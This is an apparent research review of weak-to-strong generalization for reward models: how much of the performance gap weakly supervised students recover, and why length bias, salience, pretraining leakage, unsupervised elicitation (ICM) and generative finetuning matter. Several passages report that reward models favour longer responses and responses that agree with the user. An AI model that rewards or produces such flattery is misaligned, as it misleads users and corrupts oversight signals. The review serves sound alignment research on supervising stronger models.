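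*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects earlier findings that longer responses are overrepresented among the preferred ones in preference datasets. It also lists other biases that the papers it cites report in state-of-the-art reward models, including a preference for responses that agree with the user.

Training a reward model not to rely on a cue does not always work. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.37 between response length and score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark for a reward model from the research institute AllenAI, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A rank correlation of 0 means longer responses tend to score neither higher nor lower, and 1 means a longer response always scores higher. A correction meant to reduce the bias raised the correlation to 0.44. Models that had already been trained to eliminate length bias still had correlations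 of roughly 0.27 to 0.30. These correlations don't measure error directly, since longer answers may often be better.

For PGR, it matters whether the supervisor relies on a cue more than the ceiling model does. If both favor long answers to the same degree because the raters do, a student that copies the habit loses nothing relative to the ceiling. On the Anthropic helpfulness data, a supervisor that always picked the longer response would be wrong on 41% of the comparisons. The Llama ceiling that Le and colleagues trained on this data got 72.6% right, so it must have been right on at least about a third of the comparisons that the length rule gets wrong. A student that copied the rule would get those comparisons wrong.

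But a correlation between length and preference does not by itself prevent good recovery. On the same dataset, Le and colleagues' Llama student matched its ceiling, with a supervisor that was only about three points worse and had evidently learned more than length. Small base models like those in OpenAI's experiment may rely on length more heavily.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) theoretically analyzes a setting in which most examples fit a misleading cue and a minority do not. For example, the task might be to tell cows from camels when most cows stand in pastures and most camels in deserts. The small supervisor mixes up animal and background more than the large student does. With enough weak labels, the student always improves on its supervisor if atypical examples make up the same share of both models' training data. The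 gain tends to shrink as the difference between the shares grows, and it can disappear however many weak labels there are.

In preference data, the atypical examples would be comparisons in which the shorter answer is better. OpenAI trained the supervisor and student on two halves of the same data, so both halves should have had about the same share of these comparisons, which is the favorable case. The theory concerns regression, and Liu and colleagues tested it on image datasets. It also assumes that both models can express the right answer and differ only in how efficiently they learn it. The theory shows that a supervisor's shortcuts need not stop its student from improving, but it can't predict how much of the gap a reward model would recover.

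A student may also have some of the supervisor's errors before training starts. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found a correlation of −0.85 between the gain from weak-to-strong training and the similarity of the supervisor and the untrained student. Much of this reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models, and after controlling for it the correlation was −0.35. OpenAI's models share an architecture and pretraining data, so they may well have had similar weaknesses in judging chatbot answers. But the models used for the language tasks shared these too, and it is unknown whether their weaknesses overlapped more on comparisons.

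Le and colleagues found a hint that students learn cues that don't carry over to other data. A Qwen student trained on weak labels for Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on that dataset but by only 0.52 points on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. We would expect this if the student had learned cues specific to the first dataset, though those cues could come from the comparisons themselves as easily as from the supervisor's mistakes.

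### Why imitation is not enough

Students copy their supervisors' errors in reward modeling, but they do so on the other tasks too. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, report significant overfitting to wrong weak labels in mathematics, which has objectively correct answers. Imitation can explain why students recovered less of the gap in reward modeling than on the language tasks only if it does more damage in reward modeling.

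The early-stopping results suggest that learning the weak supervisor's mistakes explains only a small part of the reward models' low performance gap recovered (PGR). Ground-truth early stopping would raise a typical reward model's PGR from about 10% to about 15%, while the largest students on language tasks often exceeded 50% without it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the language-task students received more weight updates and so had more opportunity to overfit. A reward model trained the same way might have gained more from early stopping, but that gain could come from a lower PGR at the end of training, without any increase in the peak that early stopping can reach.

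A better defense of the imitation hypothesis is that early stopping undoes only the errors a student learns after its accuracy peaks. If the supervisor's errors are as easy to learn as the task, the student learns both at once and there is no good moment to stop. The experiment with errors on the longest prompts shows that students can learn some errors very quickly, and they could learn a preference for long responses in the same way. So, leaving aside the luck in picking the peak, the 5 points are closer to a minimum for the loss from imitation than to an estimate of the whole. On this account, students do better on the language tasks because they learn the right concept quickly, before they learn many of the errors. The explanation therefore depends as much on what the pretrained model already represents as on the supervisor.

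Repeating the flipped-label experiment on comparisons would help separate the two explanations. Researchers could take human labels, flip enough of them at random to match a weak supervisor's accuracy, and train the student on the result. If the student recovered most of the gap with random errors but only 10% with the supervisor's labels, the pattern of the supervisor's errors would explain the difference. If it did poorly with both, the problem would be the student's difficulty learning preferences. Public preference datasets would be enough to start.

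## How well pretrained models represent human preferences

The salience explanation depends on what the student learned in pretraining. If the student already has a concept that roughly fits the labels, a little training may be enough to make it apply that concept, and it can do so more accurately than its supervisor. Otherwise, it has to build a concept from the labels, including the supervisor's errors. On this explanation, reward models recovered little of the gap because "the answer these raters preferred" is less available to a base model than the concepts behind the language benchmarks.

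Truth is the usual example of a concept to elicit. *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, a post on how the method fits into a wider alignment plan, describes training a large model on questions that people can answer so that it will also tell the truth on questions they can't. Unlike the truth of a statement, a rater's choice between two answers depends on the rater's instructions, tastes and available time, and the text of the answers reveals little about these.

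### A faint concept or competing concepts

The student model might represent the concept of human preference so faintly that even correct labels take a long time to bring the concept out. Or it might clearly represent several similar concepts, such as helpfulness, politeness and polish, that usually favor the same answer. The weak labels would then fit all of them fairly well, and the student could learn one that the raters weren't using. A few accurate human labels should be enough to pick out the right concept if it is clear, but a faint one would need many.

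With plenty of data, competing concepts hurt recovery mainly when the supervisor's errors favor the wrong concept. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the raters' preference and "the more polished answer" conflict on 20 of every 100 comparisons. If the weak labels match the raters' preference on 13 of those 20, thousands of comparisons make it clear that this preference fits the labels better than polish does. If the supervisor is biased toward polish and its labels match the raters' preference on only 8, polish fits better, and collecting more labels doesn't help. In that case, the salience explanation overlaps with the imitation explanation.

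Learning the wrong concept would explain a small recovery only if that concept also matched human labels poorly. With a supervisor at 60% accuracy and a ceiling of 72%, a student that switched entirely to a concept matching 66% of the human labels would have a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 50%. For a PGR of about 10%, the concept would have to match only about 61% of them. "Pick the longer answer" is roughly that poor, matching 59% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

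### Pretraining leakage

Preferences might be less salient partly because of what is in base models' pretraining data. Burns and colleagues point out that many of their language tasks probably appeared there in some form, for instance as questions on online forums, and they call this pretraining leakage. Simple science questions like those in SciQ almost certainly appeared.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* does not use leakage to explain the difference between language tasks and reward modeling, but leakage could contribute to it. Forum posts often contain the answers to science questions, but presumably not the choices OpenAI's raters made between two chatbot answers, because those choices are in a proprietary dataset. Some leakage would still occur, since reviews, edits and arguments about good advice are all over the web, but it would concern what people like in general.

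If this is right, recovery should be higher on tasks whose answers were common in pretraining text. Burns and colleagues also conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than finetuning, because prompting works best on tasks that resemble the model's pretraining text. They left that conjecture for future work and did not test for leakage on preferences.

Their chess results make leakage look less decisive. The pretraining data included games between players rated 1800 or higher, in the same notation as the puzzles, yet recovery was near zero with the smallest supervisors. Those games record the moves people played, while the puzzles require the best move, so a student may have had to choose between two similar concepts there as well.

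The other result comes from image classification. The team used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label 40,000 images, then trained two simple classifiers on those labels, using features from DINO, a family of vision models pretrained on images without labels. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%. The two students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, against ceilings of 63.7% and 74.9%, which is a PGR of 58% and 42%. A model can therefore recover about half of the gap on a task that was not part of its pretraining. The chess and image results together suggest that pretraining on related text is neither sufficient nor necessary for good recovery.

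A direct test on preferences would need two sets of comparisons in the same format. In one, the winner would be visible online, as with forum answers that have public vote counts. In the other, raters would judge new answers privately. If leakage matters much, students with the same supervisor should recover more of the gap on the public set. Le and colleagues' results on public data can't replace this test because their models had already been trained to follow instructions, which exposes a model to a great deal of human judgment about answers.

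### Measuring salience with prompts and probes

The simplest way to test whether a model has a concept is to prompt it. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without examples, and a few-shot prompt adds a handful of labeled examples. Neither changes the model's weights, so a good score means that the model could already do the task.

Burns and colleagues compared prompting with finetuning on seven language tasks, using correct labels. Prompting did poorly for most model sizes but improved sharply with scale, and for the largest models a prompt with five examples was competitive with finetuning on many tasks. They also tried prompts with five examples labeled by the weak supervisor. For the largest students, these prompts matched or beat naive finetuning on weak labels, although finetuning with the confidence loss generally did better still. So the concepts behind these seven tasks were easy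 to elicit from the largest models. Burns and colleagues report no such experiment for reward modeling.

Another method is the linear probe. The researcher freezes the model, records its internal activations $h$ for each example, and trains only a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ to predict the label:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Because the probe can only add up features that the model has already computed, high accuracy means that the concept is laid out in a form that is easy to read. Burns and colleagues applied probes to the model's final activations and averaged the results over a subset of the language tasks:

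| Training | Average accuracy on language tasks |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, human labels | 72% |
| Finetune on weak labels, then probe with human labels | 78% |
| Finetune the whole model on human labels | 82% |

The base model's activations contain a good part of what it needs for these tasks, but not all of it in linear form. Finetuning on error-filled weak labels raises the probe's accuracy to 78%, closing six of the ten missing points. That is also noticeably higher than the weakly trained student's own accuracy, so weak training had made the right concept clearer inside the student than its answers showed. The probe needs human labels to find that concept, so the result helps diagnose the problem but doesn't provide a usable method. Burns and colleagues suggested that a later method might build on it by finetuning on weak labels first, then using a simpler, probe-based technique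 to find the concept.

These three numbers are the 2023 paper's best evidence that weak labels can make a concept more salient, and they come only from language tasks. They also cover only the last layer, so a concept that is easier to read from the middle layers would seem less salient than it is.

### Preference judgments without human labels

A more demanding test is whether a base model can sort good answers from bad with no labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It searches for a set of labels that make sense together according to the model, on the theory that such labels probably reflect a single concept the model already has. For a dataset $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, it tries to maximize

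$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

The sum is the "mutual predictability" of the labels. For each example, it measures how probable the model $\theta$ finds the label after reading all the other labeled examples. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts logical contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. For comparisons, the only logical rule is that A can't be better than B while B is better than A. There are far too many possible label sets to check them all, so ICM builds one up gradually:

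1. It starts with a few examples, typically eight, and labels them at random.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable, given the examples labeled so far.
3. It looks for contradictions and resolves each one in the way that gives the highest score.
4. It keeps the change if $U$ goes up. If $U$ goes down, it sometimes keeps the change anyway, which helps it escape from bad starting labels, but it does this less and less as the search goes on.

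The researchers can then finetune the model on the labels or put them in a prompt. They tested ICM on Llama 3 base models with three tasks. One was to judge whether solutions to school math problems (GSM8K) are correct, and another was to spot common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The third used comparisons from the Alpaca dataset, where the model has to decide which of two responses is more helpful and harmless. Here are the accuracies after finetuning, along with two baselines that use no labels:

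| Method | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 48% | 60% | 50% |
| Contrast-Consistent Search | 67.0% | 63.0% | 53.0% |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1% | 81.9% | 65.2% |
| Correct labels (Alpaca: one human rating each) | 78.1% | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| ICM labels | 77.0% | 90.9% | 68.0% |

Contrast-Consistent Search, an older technique, trains a probe to score a statement and its negation confidently and in opposite directions. It barely beat chance on the preference comparisons and did better on the other two tasks, which could mean that preferences are harder to find in a model's activations. But zero-shot prompting was near chance on math too, where ICM later reached 77%, so a base model's failure to answer a plain question doesn't show that it lacks the concept.

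ICM's 68.0% accuracy on Alpaca is hard to reconcile with the idea that large models represent human preferences only faintly. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model with no human labels did slightly better than the same model trained on them. The lead is small, though, and with 933 test comparisons, sampling error alone is about 1.5 points for each accuracy. The comparison also favors ICM, because each training label came from one rater and can include that rater's mistakes, while each test label was a majority vote of four raters. Wen and colleagues don't report a model trained on majority votes, so we don't know how far 68% is below the best achievable accuracy.

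The concept ICM found is also general. It was stated in the prompt as "more helpful and harmless" and tested against the consensus of several people. The ChatGPT reward models instead had to predict individual choices by raters with their own instructions. A base model could represent general helpfulness well and still miss much of what determined those raters' choices.

When the team removed the rule against contradictions, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label, which rarely happened on TruthfulQA. This hints that the search needed the rule to favor helpfulness over a competing trivial pattern, but could usually find truth without it. Other differences between the datasets could also be responsible.

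Wen and colleagues also checked whether ICM succeeded only because models are good at ignoring wrong labels. They took correct labels, flipped some at random until they were as accurate as ICM's, and put each set in a prompt. The ICM labels worked substantially better. This seems to contradict the flipped-label experiments of Burns and colleagues, in which random errors were the easiest kind to overcome. The results probably differ because a prompt holds only a few hundred examples at most, too few for random errors to average out. ICM's errors are mistakes the model would make anyway, so they affect its answers less.

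The team then moved to commercial models and used ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for reward models built on Claude base models. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, these averaged 0.69 accuracy with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and 0.79 with Claude 4 Sonnet. With Haiku, ICM slightly beat production-grade human labels on the same 5,000 comparisons. With Sonnet, human labels did better on average. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, one with hard chat comparisons and one with math, most of the reward models were close to chance, but Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 0.66. Sonnet evidently learned something from those labels that ICM could not elicit from it.

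Finally, they trained two versions of a Claude 4 Sonnet assistant, one against each reward model. The version without human labels matched the other on average, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on math and code. The scores came from a reward model for Claude 4 Opus rather than from people, so they show agreement with Anthropic's existing standard more than what users would prefer. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applied ICM to moral judgments. Starting from 4,000 examples, it produced a reward model, built on a Mistral model, that reached 71.3% to 75.4% accuracy, close to that of one trained on human labels.

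All of this evidence concerns what a strong model can do on its own. It makes it unlikely that recent large models represent general helpfulness only very faintly, but it doesn't rule this out for the students in the 2023 experiment. It also remains quite possible that models represent competing concepts.

### When a different concept is more salient

Wen and colleagues designed one task to make their method, ICM, fail. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and the researchers always labeled that poem as the better one. The judging model's only instruction was to decide which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because a model's idea of a good poem has nothing to do with the sun.

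Any language model can tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", so the concept in this case isn't faint. But the model had no reason to connect it with "better". A weak supervisor's labels would have supplied that reason within a few examples, even if many of the labels were wrong. The model's failure without labels is therefore not good evidence that weak-to-strong training would fail.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the data contains a more prominent concept than the one the researchers want (*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*). They took pairs of math solutions, one right and one wrong, and added an irrelevant feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair. When the feature was a character in the prompt who agreed with that solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage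 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense by less than 2.

Another test used political statements labeled separately for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method's answers tracked leaning. When it asked about accuracy, the answers from all but one kind of method still tracked leaning more closely than accuracy. Most of the methods picked out whichever property was most prominent in the model, regardless of the question.

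Agreement with a person in the prompt is a worrying feature for preference data, because reward models tend to favor responses that agree with the user. But Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, and most of the methods they tested had no labels from the task itself, whereas weak labels contain some information about which concept the supervisor meant. Their warning about benchmarks applies more directly. They expect standard preference datasets to make unsupervised methods look better than they are, because many of these datasets contain no concept more prominent than the intended one. This is a reason for caution about ICM's results on Alpaca.

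### Asking the model directly

In the forum discussion of the 2023 paper, one reader doubted that anyone would train a large model on bad labels if it already represents what people want. The reader argued that when people can't understand what a system is doing, their preference labels are close to random, but they can still say what they want in general terms, such as "do a good job" and "don't hurt anyone". Developers could teach a model to follow instructions on tasks that people can check, and it would probably keep following them on harder tasks. A simple instruction would then be at least a strong baseline, and presumably better than labels known to be bad.

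The Alpaca results partly support this. GPT-4o, which had already learned to follow instructions, supplied labels by majority vote over ten attempts. Training on them gave 65.2%, about the same as the 65.5% from human labels, each given by one person. But GPT-4o was trained on a lot of human feedback about which answers are good, the strong supervision that the weak-to-strong experiment withholds. ICM also did better than GPT-4o's labels on all three tasks, and Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's judgment of helpfulness is limited by the human data behind it.

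Burns and colleagues preferred finetuning for a different reason. Prompting encourages a language model to produce text that a person might plausibly have written, so a superhuman model might give only a human-level answer. Finetuning encourages the model to output what it knows, however it came to know it. The reader's proposal also assumes that obedience learned on easy tasks carries over to tasks nobody can check. That is plausible, but it is a claim about generalization from limited supervision, much like the one the 2023 experiment was designed to test.

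Much depends on whether people can put the preference into words. One sentence would be enough for the sun poems, but it couldn't fully describe what a group of raters likes, and a reward model is trained to learn the rest from examples. For the ChatGPT data, the useful experiment would compare a student trained on weak labels with a large model given the raters' written instructions. Burns and colleagues report prompting results only for language tasks and chess.

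### Avoiding a circular explanation

Using salience to explain a result is circular if researchers infer the salience from that same result. If a student recovers little of the gap, they can conclude that the concept wasn't salient, then use the lack of salience to explain the poor recovery. Burns and colleagues leave the definition of salience as an open question, and Canavan and colleagues reason partly in this circular way when they suggest that agreement is more salient than punctuation because it did more damage. The sun poems test avoids this problem because the researchers predicted the failure before they ran it.

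Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a definition that doesn't depend on the outcome. In their theoretical model, the pretraining data has one dominant direction $v$, the task depends on another direction $v_*$, and both have length 1. Their alignment coefficient is

$$\rho = |v^\top v_*|$$

It is 1 when pretraining has emphasized exactly what the task needs and 0 when the two are unrelated. In this model, a student that starts from random weights learns essentially nothing, even from correct labels, and ends up worse than its weak supervisor. If pretraining has placed the student close enough to $v_*$, the student improves at first and then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias.

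Yao and colleagues also tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the pretraining of the Pythia and OLMo language models. Weak-to-strong gains were absent early in pretraining and emerged later. The gains correlated with how far the model encoded concepts as linear directions, which was measured separately from PGR. But many things improve during pretraining, so this correlation can't show that linear representation causes the gains. An experiment that changes salience directly would give stronger evidence, and Burns and colleagues tried this for reward models with generative finetuning.

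A fair test of the salience explanation would measure preferences and language concepts in the same way before any weak training, and only then look at PGR. In the 2023 results on the language tasks, the probe scored 22 points above chance and full finetuning scored 32 points above, so the probe captured about 69% of finetuning's gain over chance. If the same share held for a reward model with a 72% ceiling, a probe trained on human labels should score about 65%. A score near 65% would mean that preferences are about as available as the language concepts, so low salience could not explain why students recovered so much less. A score near 55% would support the faint-concept version. Public preference data would be enough for this test if the students start from base models and recover as little of the gap as OpenAI's did.

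## Finetuning on the comparison text without the labels

If a base model represents raters' preferences only faintly, making those preferences more salient before training on weak labels should help recover more of the gap. Burns and colleagues tested this with generative finetuning. They first finetuned the base model to predict the text of the comparisons, without labels showing which response won, and then trained it as a reward model. This worked best of the methods they tried on reward modeling.

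This finetuning also brings the experiment closer to normal practice. Developers usually start a reward model from a model already trained on demonstrations of good answers, whereas the naive students started from base models. Burns and colleagues reused the comparison data for the finetuning instead of adding new demonstrations.

### The extra training step

1. Each comparison has a prompt and at least two responses. The team ignored the labels and paired the prompt with every one of its responses, including those that raters ranked worst.
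2. The base model trained to predict the text of these pairs, with the same kind of loss as in pretraining.
3. The team then turned the model into a reward model and trained it on the weak labels as before.

The first two steps treat a prompt and response as one sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, which are words or pieces of words. The language-modeling loss adds up how surprising each token was, given the tokens before it:

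$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that it gave 0.1 adds 2.30. The last step uses the same preference loss as naive finetuning, with the weak supervisor's probability $q$ and the student's probability $p$:

$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\big[\,q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)\,\big] $$

Replacing $q$ with $1-q$ reverses the direction in which the preference loss pushes the two scores. The text loss doesn't contain $q$ and treats both responses alike, so it would be the same if the raters had made the opposite choice.

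Finetuning on the comparison text without the labels uses both responses in each pair, whereas ordinary supervised finetuning applies the same loss only to selected answers. In *Synergistic Weak-Strong Collaboration by Aligning Preferences* (2025), for instance, each query comes with one correct answer for the model to learn. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) describes a version for preference data, in which the model trains on the responses that human raters chose before it becomes a reward model. In a weak-to-strong experiment, that would give the student some of the human labels it is not supposed to have. Training on the chosen and rejected responses together avoids revealing those labels.

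### The precedent from product reviews

The idea that predicting text can bring out a concept comes partly from work on sentiment. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without sentiment labels. They found that one of the network's 4,096 internal units tracked the sentiment of the text. A simple cutoff on that unit sorted IMDB movie reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, and a classifier that used all 4,096 units reached only 92.88%. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value made the network generate reviews with the corresponding sentiment.

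With the network's features, about a dozen labeled examples from another set of movie-review sentences were also enough to match baselines trained on the full dataset. A weak-to-strong student would ideally have features like these. If a concept is that easy to find, training mostly has to locate it, and even labels with many errors might be enough.

But the precedent is a loose one. Burns and colleagues describe it as finetuning, while Radford and colleagues trained their network from scratch. The network's advantage was also mostly limited to text like its training data. It beat the best earlier result by 3.8 points on movie reviews and 5.1 points on customer reviews, some of which were almost certainly in its training data. It trailed the best earlier method by 0.9 points on a dataset that tests whether a sentence is subjective, and by 4.8 points on one that tests what opinion a sentence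 expresses.

Another difference is that a reviewer's sentiment affects the words of the review, so a model that tracks sentiment will predict those words better. A rater judges a response only after it is written, so the rater's preference affects none of its words. Predicting responses might still teach a model something about quality, since an answer that begins with a muddled sentence will probably continue that way, but it doesn't directly teach the model what the raters cared about.

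### How much recovery improved

Generative finetuning raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) on reward modeling by approximately 10 to 20%. Burns and colleagues must mean percentage points, because a relative increase of 20% would only take a typical PGR from 10% to 12%. They reached 30 to 40% by adding ground-truth early stopping, which alone raised PGR by only about 5 points, so most of the increase must have come from generative finetuning. The two gains are therefore roughly additive, which suggests that the methods address different causes of the lost performance. Early stopping limits how much of the supervisor's error the student learns late in training, while generative finetuning changes the student before that training begins.

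Burns and colleagues call the combined result competitive with the language and chess tasks. It is competitive with naive finetuning on those tasks, but ground-truth early stopping would also add about 15 points to the language tasks. With early stopping on both, reward modeling would still be behind the better language results. Without it, reward modeling's PGR would be somewhere around 20 to 30%, so most of the gap would remain.

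The plots for this experiment label student sizes only up to a hundredth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, while the main reward-modeling results go up to GPT-4 itself, so it is unclear whether the largest students would gain as much.

### Why the ceiling needs the same step

Generative finetuning also improved the models that trained on human labels. If the student got the extra step and the ceiling model didn't, PGR would compare a student with a ceiling that is too low for it. Here is an invented example, in which the step adds 2 points to the accuracy of any model that gets it:

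| Models that get generative finetuning | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 61% | 70% | 10% |
| Student | 60% | 63% | 70% | 30% |
| Student and ceiling | 60% | 63% | 72% | 25% |
| All three | 62% | 63% | 72% | 10% |

PGR seems to rise by 20 points against the old ceiling, but it rises by only 15 against a ceiling that had the same training. The old ceiling inflates PGR by the ratio of the two gaps, here 12 to 10. Burns and colleagues used the adjusted ceiling for their main result, so their 10 to 20 points do not include this inflation.

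In the third row, though, the student and the ceiling both improved by 2 points, and the student made no better use of its weak labels. PGR still rose from 10% to 25%, about as much as Burns and colleagues reported, because the supervisor did not improve. A general improvement from reading the comparison text could produce their main result, even with the adjusted ceiling.

The apparent gain disappears when the supervisor also gets the step, as in the last row. This makes a variant in the appendix of the 2023 paper, where supervisors and students all went through generative finetuning, more informative than the main experiment. PGR still improved in that variant, though the text doesn't include the size of the improvement. This is evidence against the idea that the whole gain is a uniform improvement, but it doesn't rule it out, because a better supervisor also supplies better labels. In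 the last row, a student trained on those labels would probably score somewhat above 63%, which would raise PGR a little even if the extra training had not increased salience.

### What the students may have gained

Burns and colleagues interpret the improvement as a sign that preferences became more salient. If so, it best fits the version of the salience explanation in which the base model's concept of quality is faint, because the extra training could make a faint concept easier to read. The training contains no labels, so it gives the student no information about which of several clear concepts the raters were using, and it might strengthen "the more polished answer" as easily as "the more helpful answer". However, Burns and colleagues did not measure salience before and after the step. They report linear-probe results for language tasks and image classification, but none for reward modeling.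 Such probes on the reward models would have shown whether human preferences became easier to read from the activations or whether the students improved in some other way.

Another possibility is that the students just got used to dialogue. Base models are trained mostly on web pages, books and other documents, while the comparisons consist of conversations between a user and an assistant. If this format is unfamiliar, a model may represent everything about the conversations less well, including their quality. The improvement in the ceiling is consistent with this, as are the results of Radford and colleagues, whose network had a clear advantage only on reviews. If so, the step would help with any judgment about conversations, such as whether the assistant had understood the question, and not only with preferences.

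The least welcome possibility is that the responses leaked information. The training text contained no preference labels, but Burns and colleagues point out that people or stronger models may have written some of the responses. A student trained on those responses would see better answers than it could write itself. They compare this to pretraining leakage, but add that reward modeling is still far from trivial with this help, and the modest recovery supports that. The 2024 version of the paper keeps the result but drops this caveat from its description of the method.

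Including the worst-ranked responses doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a strong model wrote most of the responses, a weak model wrote the rest, and raters usually preferred the strong model's answers. A base model trained to predict all of them would assign higher probability to the strong model's style because it was more common. The probability of a response would then partly predict which response the raters preferred, even though the training used no labels. If the two models had contributed equally, the base model could still learn to tell their styles apart, and it would then learn from a few weak labels which style raters usually preferred.

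This matters because the same help would not be available for superhuman models. Nobody could supply responses from something stronger than the model in training, though developers could still finetune it on its own answers, or on those of people and weaker models. The students in the plots probably did see responses from more capable models, since most students were far smaller than GPT-4 and the comparisons came from data for training ChatGPT's reward models.

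### Separating the explanations

Burns and colleagues suggest collecting responses only from weaker models, and leave this for future work. An experiment along these lines could run on public data. Every student would train on the same weak labels and take the same test, and only the text for generative finetuning would differ:

- the original responses from the comparison data;
- new responses to the same prompts, written by models no stronger than the weak supervisor;
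- conversations on unrelated prompts, written by the same weak models.

If students gained as much from the weak models' responses to the same prompts as from the original responses, leakage from stronger authors could not be the cause. If unrelated conversations helped just as much, students would probably have gained by getting used to dialogue. If the weak responses helped but the unrelated conversations did not, that would favor the salience reading, though the prompts might also teach students something about the subjects in the test.

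If the weak responses did not help, the result would be harder to interpret. There could have been leakage in the original experiment, or weak responses could be poor preparation for judging strong ones. Testing separately on comparisons between two weak responses would help distinguish these explanations. Each version would also need its own ceiling and a supervisor with the same extra training, for the reasons in the table above.

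Researchers could check for leakage with less compute, and without a reward model, by measuring how often the generatively finetuned model assigns a higher average probability per token to the response raters preferred. They could then run the same test on the base model. If the finetuned model did much better, it would have learned something about which responses win from the text alone. That wouldn't show whether strong authors were responsible, but if both models scored near chance, it would be less likely that the mixture of authors had revealed which responses raters preferred.

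### Later work

A limited search found no weak-to-strong experiment that directly replicates generative finetuning on open reward models, and no ablation that changes the source of the text. Several later papers use related techniques for other purposes.

*GRAM* (2025) describes the closest experiment. Its reward models start from Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and first train on response pairs from a public preference dataset, without the labels. This step is meant to make the reward models generalize better, and the experiment has no weak supervisor. The Llama models had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what the extra step would do for a base model.

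*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) trains a reward model's text-predicting output and its scoring output together, so that learning to score doesn't distort the model's internal features too much. But one of its text losses, direct preference optimization (DPO), needs the preference labels because it makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. In a weak-to-strong experiment, those labels would come from the weak supervisor, and the student could learn the supervisor's errors through both outputs.

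*Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024) reports weak-to-strong results on ChatGPT reward modeling, but they are hard to count as independent evidence because OpenAI has not released the ChatGPT comparisons. The 2024 findings for all three tasks closely match those of the 2023 paper, including a PGR that rarely exceeds 20% on reward modeling.

A replication would have to start from base models. Le and colleagues' students had already learned to follow instructions, so they may have started with much of what generative finetuning gave OpenAI's students, along with more direct information about which answers people like.

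## Changing how the reward model is initialized

Generative finetuning is one way to change the student's starting point before it sees any weak labels. A reward model has two parts to initialize. The body is the pretrained network, which maps a prompt and response to a vector of activations $h$. The scoring head is a new final layer, a single weight vector $w$ that converts those activations into a score, $M = w \cdot h$.

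The reward model's body could start as a base model, a model further trained on demonstrations of good answers, a model that follows instructions, or one that has already learned to predict other people's preferences. Burns and colleagues used only base models, and Le and colleagues used only models that follow instructions. The two studies also used different data and model sizes, so comparing their results can't show how much the choice of body matters.

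### The scoring head

A language model's original final layer has one weight vector for every token. Multiplying $h$ by a token's vector gives a number that rises with the model's probability for that token coming next. The new output layer started from the vectors for "0" and "1" on the language tasks, and from the vector for an arbitrary token in the reward models. Before training, a reward model's score for a response therefore reflected how likely an unrelated token was to follow it.

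A poor starting head could do more than delay learning. If $p$ is the student's probability that $c_2$ wins and $q$ is the supervisor's, one step of training moves the activations for $c_2$ by an amount proportional to

$$(q - p)\,w$$

and moves those for $c_1$ the opposite way. The head also adjusts, but at first the body changes its activations along a direction that has nothing to do with quality. This might damage features that the student needs.

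A less arbitrary start would be the difference between the vectors for two words, such as "good" and "bad". The untrained score would then be

$$(w_{\text{good}} - w_{\text{bad}}) \cdot h = \log \frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}$$

so the reward model would begin by ranking responses according to which word the base model expects next, ideally after a question about the response's quality. That would be the closest equivalent to "0" and "1". Burns and colleagues describe their choice of token without comparing it with an alternative, so its contribution to the 10% recovery is unknown.

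### The 2023 attempts to protect pretrained features

Burns and colleagues came closest to testing the role of the head with a two-stage method that first trains only the head, with the body frozen, and then finetunes everything. Because the head already points in a useful direction when the second stage begins, finetuning should distort the body's features less. They found no improvement over ordinary finetuning.

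They also tried several ways of limiting how far the student could move toward the weak labels:

- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each layer. The correction has to be the product of two thin matrices, and their width, the rank, limits what it can express. Changing the rank didn't help.
- Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero, and dropout, which switches off random activations during training, brought no significant improvement.
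- Averaging the student's weights over the course of training brought no improvement either.

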